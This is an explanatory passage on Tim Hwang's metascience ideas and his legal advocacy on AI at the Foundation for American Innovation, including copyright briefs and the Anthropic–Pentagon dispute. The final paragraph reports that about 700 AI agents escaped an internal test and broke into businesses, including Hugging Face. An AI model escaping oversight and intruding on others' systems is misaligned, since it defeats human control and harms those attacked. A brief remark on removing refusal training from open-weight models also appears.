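A similar process may occur in research. In a 2019 study, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin examined what happened in the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published about 8% more, and the outsiders' papers were especially likely to be highly cited. This suggests that leading scientists can hold back competing ideas, perhaps without meaning to. A government that wanted more creative destruction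 might therefore reserve money for newcomers, although doing so could drive out productive groups too soon.

Idea Machines also lists the different "clock speeds" of regulation and technology among the subjects. Williams's research on drugs illustrates the problem. A patent lasts 20 years, and a company normally files for one before clinical trials begin, so a drug that needs two years of trials has 18 years of protection left, while one that needs 18 years of trials has only two. Because the patent term is the same for every drug, it favours research that can be finished quickly. Williams and her colleagues found that companies were neglecting cancer treatments that took a long time to test.

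### Small grants for long experiments

In his essay "Long Science", Hwang argued that experiments lasting for decades are rare, even though they can be simple and cheap. In a passage quoted in Roblog's *Long Science* (2023), he suggested a grant called TILT, for "tiny investment, long term". A foundation or government agency would pay a researcher a relatively small amount each year for "say twenty or thirty years".

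The biologist Richard Lenski's work shows why the length could matter. In 1988 he began growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. After about 15 years, one of them evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which the species normally can't do. A project that ended after a standard grant of up to five years would have missed it. Short gaps in funding can also break long records of the natural world. Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, and budget cuts interrupted the series in 1964.

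The sums are manageable. A grant of $10,000 a year for 25 years would cost $250,000. A funder earning 4% a year above inflation could set aside about $156,000 at the start and still raise the payments in line with prices. Without those increases, inflation of 3% a year would halve the value of the payments by the end. The funder would also need rules for replacing researchers who retire and stopping projects that become pointless.

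TILT resembles the Awesome Foundation in its use of small sums, but it requires much more patience from funder and recipient. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offer some evidence on how scientists might respond. They presented a representative sample of American academics with hypothetical grants that varied randomly in size and length. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they already had tenure. Both longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed. These effects were small, and researchers were very reluctant to accept less money in return for more time.

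That last result is a problem for TILT as a general reform, since TILT offers this exchange. The result matters less if the aim is to find the few people who want to maintain an experiment for 30 years. Tenured professors are the most likely candidates, because someone else pays their salaries and they can expect to keep their jobs. A small grant would do little for the medical researchers Williams described.

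### Can anyone measure science as a whole?

Economists can add cars and haircuts together because both have prices, but scientific findings usually have no price and no agreed unit for counting them. Citations are the usual substitute, but Indiana University's *About the Big Science Survey* states that no empirical evidence supports treating them as a measure of scientific impact. Studies of the economic return on public research avoid citations, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* warns that these studies' estimates differ wildly depending on the method and data.

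Whether science seems to be slowing down depends heavily on how it is measured. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk counted a paper as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the older work it was based on. They found that the average score had fallen steeply since 1945. The next year, Vincent Holst and colleagues traced much of this fall to missing data. The databases recorded no references for many older papers, and the formula automatically gave such papers the highest score.

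A government that had acted on the 2023 figures might have tried to reverse a decline that was partly the result of a clerical error. This does not rule out macroscience. Governments use the unemployment rate even though it doesn't measure output, and a science agency could similarly track the age of grant winners, how long they wait for money or the share of findings that other laboratories can repeat. Hwang's wish for indicators of a field's health is therefore easier to defend than a scientific version of gross domestic product. But such indicators would not show whether physics deserved more money than biology.

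*The Economy of Knowing*, by Aishwarya Khanduja and Stuart Buck, raises a different problem with steering science from above. Buck runs the Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes to American research funding. He and Khanduja also borrow from economics, but they divide metascience into two levels. The macro level covers funding, publishing and institutions, and the micro level covers how individual scientists reason, whom they trust and what they fear. They argue that reforms often fail because their designers consider only one level.

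Their main example is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Journals adopted it to stop researchers from reporting only the analyses that worked. Some responded with vague plans, or with plans so long that nobody would check them. Khanduja and Buck also describe NIH awards meant to support new directions. A scientist who examined the winners found that most or all were continuing their earlier work. Several of these examples come from private conversations, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

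The same problem could affect Hwang's indicators. If a field's funding depended on how often it dropped old ideas, researchers could present minor changes as new theories. Hwang aired a broader form of this criticism on The Macroscience Podcast, which he hosts, in an interview with the political scientist Jon Askonas. The episode notes mention metascience as a "technocratic endeavor" and the "fundamental irrationality of breakthrough innovations". If breakthroughs really are irrational, governments can't plan them, though they can make room for them.

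Recent policy has moved towards testing particular methods of funding. The United Kingdom set up a Metascience Unit in 2024, and IFP has proposed similar units for American agencies. One of its suggested experiments would randomly choose which NIH panels can use "golden tickets", which let a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the others dislike. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* reports that the US National Science Foundation has also created X-Labs, with up to $1.5 billion for teams working towards set goals. Neither approach needs a single measure of science, because an agency only has to compare one way of spending money with another. They would help less with TILT, whose full results would take decades to arrive.

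### The newsletter after Hwang

Andrew Gerard, a senior metascience fellow at IFP, now runs the Macroscience newsletter. He previously helped lead the research division of the US Agency for International Development, according to Newsletterly's *Macroscience*. IFP credits the newsletter to him in its list of publications, and in late 2026 Reletter listed Gerard first among the newsletter's writers and omitted Hwang. Biographies that still call Hwang its author are out of date, though Apple's directory still lists the podcast under Hwang's name.

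The stated purpose of Gerard's newsletter is to increase "the speed and effectiveness of American science". Its issues in late 2026 covered immigration, innovation policy and metascience units, and one revisited what it means for science to slow down.

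## Legal advocacy on AI at the Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a nonprofit think tank based in Washington and Silicon Valley. It describes itself as nonpartisan, and one of its programmes teaches conservative policy staff about AI. Hwang was representing FAI in court by September 2025. In February 2026 he introduced himself as its general counsel in the first episode of *The Frontier*, an FAI podcast he hosts. He had previously been general counsel of Inflection AI, which built a chatbot, and Abridge, whose AI software writes up medical appointments.

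### Frontier Legal Defense

On 29 June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation launched Frontier Legal Defense, a legal team that Hwang leads. The foundation's announcement, *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026), predicts that courts will settle much of AI's future because Congress is gridlocked and the executive branch keeps setting precedents. It mentions disputes over copyright, data centres and government control of AI companies. The programme's page, *Frontier Legal Defense*, adds national security law and tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

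The team says it opposes government overreach, concentrated power and "incumbent rent-seeking", in which established companies use the law to extract money or keep out rivals. Hwang said AI developers had ignored the courts "at their peril". He wanted lawyers who believed the law must "secure American leadership and the American system" in a "post-AGI world", where AI can do most of the mental work that people do. According to the announcement, lawyers should apply only if they could discuss AI companies' safety policies as easily as common law.

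On 12 June, 17 days before the launch, the Commerce Department abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two of its Claude models. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Hwang made his most detailed legal argument about AI before the programme began, in an amicus brief, a document in which someone outside a lawsuit offers the court an argument. The case concerns fair use, the American rule that permits some copying of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

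Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which briefly summarise the points of law in judicial opinions. The startup Ross Intelligence built a rival search engine. Baker Botts' *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Ross v. Reuters* (2026) explains that Ross trained its model on memos that turned headnotes into questions with several possible answers. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected Ross's fair-use defence because its product served the same purpose as Westlaw.

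Ross appealed to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, and nearly a dozen outside briefs supported it, Law360 reported. Hwang signed one of them, Foundation for American Innovation (2025), on 29 September 2025. He began by arguing that Ross's users saw judicial opinions, which nobody owns. He argued that any copying of Westlaw's wording happened during training, when software turned the text into numbers and then discarded the text.

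He then had to address the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, under which commercial copying for the same purpose as the original usually counts against fair use unless the copier has some "other justification". Hwang found one in older cases about copying as a step towards something that copyright doesn't protect. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a court let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Another court let Google scan whole books for a search index that displayed only snippets.

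He drew a two-part test from these cases. The copying must be a nonpublic step towards a purpose different from the original's, and the copier must take no more than it reasonably needs. In his example, an app that reads hiking guides and displays only the trails would pass, but it would fail if it also republished the guides' descriptions and rankings.

On market harm, Hwang argued that judges should count only lost sales or licences of the headnotes' wording, and not competition between research services. He rejected two broader theories:

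- Thomson Reuters could claim lost fees for training licences. Hwang called this circular, because it assumes that copyright already gives the owner control over training.
- "Market dilution" holds that AI harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copies anyone's text. Hwang replied that copyright protects particular expression and doesn't insure authors against more works in the same genre.

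He also argued that requiring training licences would protect incumbents, because a startup with two engineers could not negotiate dozens of them as an established company with a licensing department could. He conceded that a product that showed users headnote text, or used it to generate a competing set of legal summaries, would harm Thomson Reuters in a way that copyright does cover.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the copying was necessary. Sega's rival had no practical way to learn what it needed without copying the code. Ross's system needed labelled examples, but Ross could have paid lawyers to write them from the court opinions. Hwang's own rule excludes copying when a less expressive alternative would work about as well. At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Emil Bove said that on one view of the case the headnotes were a "cheat sheet", a shortcut to public court opinions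 that Ross could have analysed itself.

The Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Hwang signed his brief. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

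Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's handling of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Hwang had also mentioned merger, but he assumed for the sake of argument that the headnotes were original enough to protect. Madigan (2026) takes the other side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Hwang's brief partly supports that warning, because he had told the judges that nearly all AI models train in the same way and that their reasoning would set a precedent for the whole field. But Ross used Westlaw's material to compete directly with Westlaw, which makes its case harder to defend than a general-purpose chatbot's, and the ruling doesn't bind courts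 in New York.

### The OpenAI copyright litigation

The largest litigation over the same questions is in New York. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and federal judge Sidney Stein now handles its case together with lawsuits by authors and other publishers. Both sides asked him in September 2026 to rule without a trial.

The Justice Department had intervened on 1 September with a filing that The Intercept published as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The Intercept has its own copyright suit against OpenAI. The department argued that training on copyrighted text is fair use because a model learns statistical patterns instead of reproducing the text for readers. It also said that licence fees would leave training to the largest technology companies and act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". Hwang had made the same point about competition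 in *Ross*, but the department put much more weight on national security.

They also agree on market dilution. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) reports the department's view that new works in the same genre don't count as market harm unless they closely resemble the originals. The department gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. It suggested that if dilution were a valid theory, she would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published. OpenAI (2026) also rejects dilution and lost training fees in its motion.

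The copyright scholar Matthew Sag agrees with most of the department's filing but thinks it separates training from output too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. Its output would be some evidence of why the developer copied the books. Hwang's rule in *Ross* handles this case better, because it excuses training only if the finished product doesn't give users the protected text.

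That condition also makes his rule harder to apply to ChatGPT, which writes prose, whereas Ross only found opinions. The Times argues that ChatGPT's answers compete with its journalism, while OpenAI cites studies suggesting that they don't replace it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). The outcome under Hwang's rule would depend largely on which side is right.

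Publishers dispute the whole approach. In a separate Californian case over the Mosaic language models, the Association of American Publishers argues in its *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) that developers copy books and articles for the quality of their expression, then use them to generate substitutes. The association and two allied groups also say that a working market for AI licences already exists and is growing.

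This is a strong answer to Hwang's charge of circularity. In *Ross* he could point out that Thomson Reuters had never tried to sell Westlaw's content as training data, but news publishers have made many deals with AI companies. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* mentions partnerships with more than 20 publications. The Justice Department replies that publishers can charge for live or paywalled material even if training is free. Sag adds that the deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that leading models need. The deals show that developers will pay for some material, but not that they could license everything they use.

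Hwang's example of the two-engineer startup also fits this case badly, because free training would help small companies but would also save money for OpenAI, an incumbent. The Authors Guild (2026) raises a different issue by accusing OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating books and trading them with each other. Neither condition in Hwang's test concerns how a developer obtained its copies.

Critics could also point to the foundation's links with the AI industry. In mid-2026 the Foundation for American Innovation announced that its senior fellow Dean Ball was joining OpenAI and would remain a non-resident fellow. It also reviewed Anthropic's models for how they handle political conversations. The *Ross* brief states that nobody except the foundation and its counsel paid for it. People without ties to the industry share the brief's conclusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, supported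 fair use in the same appeal because it considers restrictions on training a threat to everyone's freedom to learn from existing work.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, wanted to use Claude for military purposes that Anthropic would not accept. The department threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. On *The Frontier*, Hwang's colleague Sam Hammond called this potential "industrial sabotage", because every defence contractor might have to stop using Claude.

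Hwang was more sympathetic to the government. He thought it was "important for these warning shots to be fired", because AI companies should perhaps no longer see themselves as "completely independent entities". He also agreed with Hammond that Anthropic was in some ways among the most "America-first" of the AI companies, despite its Californian image.

After the department went ahead with the designation, Hwang and Sam Roland, a research fellow, filed an amicus brief supporting Anthropic's request for an emergency stay, which would suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), they argued that the government must follow the fair process Congress set out before it excludes any American company from federal contracts on security grounds.

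These positions are compatible, since officials can press a company to serve the national interest and still owe it a fair procedure. But the warning shots that Hwang welcomed included a threat to impose the same penalty, and such a threat can change a company's behaviour before any court examines whether the government followed the rules.

### Where Hwang accepts state power

Hwang also objected to the terms on which the government buys AI. On 3 April 2026, he and five colleagues commented on *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a contract clause that the General Services Administration had proposed for federal agencies using its main commercial marketplace. They argued that the clause addressed too many problems at once and ignored differences in risk between uses. An agency buying a chatbot would face the same terms as one buying software for a sensitive system.

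He still sees a role for an active state. In *The Data Crunch*, he and Josh Levine proposed a "U.S. Data Accelerator" that would open more government data to AI developers and prepare it for their use. In June he filed a brief supporting the government in *Department of the Air Force v. Prutehi Guahan*, a dispute over the disposal of old munitions in Guam. The foundation said the case would help limit the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

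Hwang therefore asked for more procedure when the government excluded Anthropic, but supported the government when environmental procedure delayed the Air Force. He could defend both positions by saying that courts should enforce what Congress wrote and no more. Both also suit his larger aim of American technological strength. Cases are harder when that aim conflicts with limits on government, as the Pentagon said it did with Anthropic. The programme's published aims include resisting overreach while "preserving alignment with the national interest", but there is no indication in them of which comes first.

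Open-weight models are difficult for a programme that relies on courts, because users can alter their own copies to remove the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. A court can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but the developer can't recall the copies that people already have. Governments can instead set rules before release or control hardware, which Hwang argued in 2018 was easier to govern than software.

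The programme's list of threats largely leaves out people injured by AI systems. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) starts with them, though it is not a reply to Hwang. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of at least two businesses, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators found that about 700 agents took part. Slabe wants a new corporate offence for preventable harm of this kind. Hwang could accept such a law if it had clear terms and fair procedures, but a company prosecuted under it would also be an obvious client for a legal team that defends AI developers against the state.
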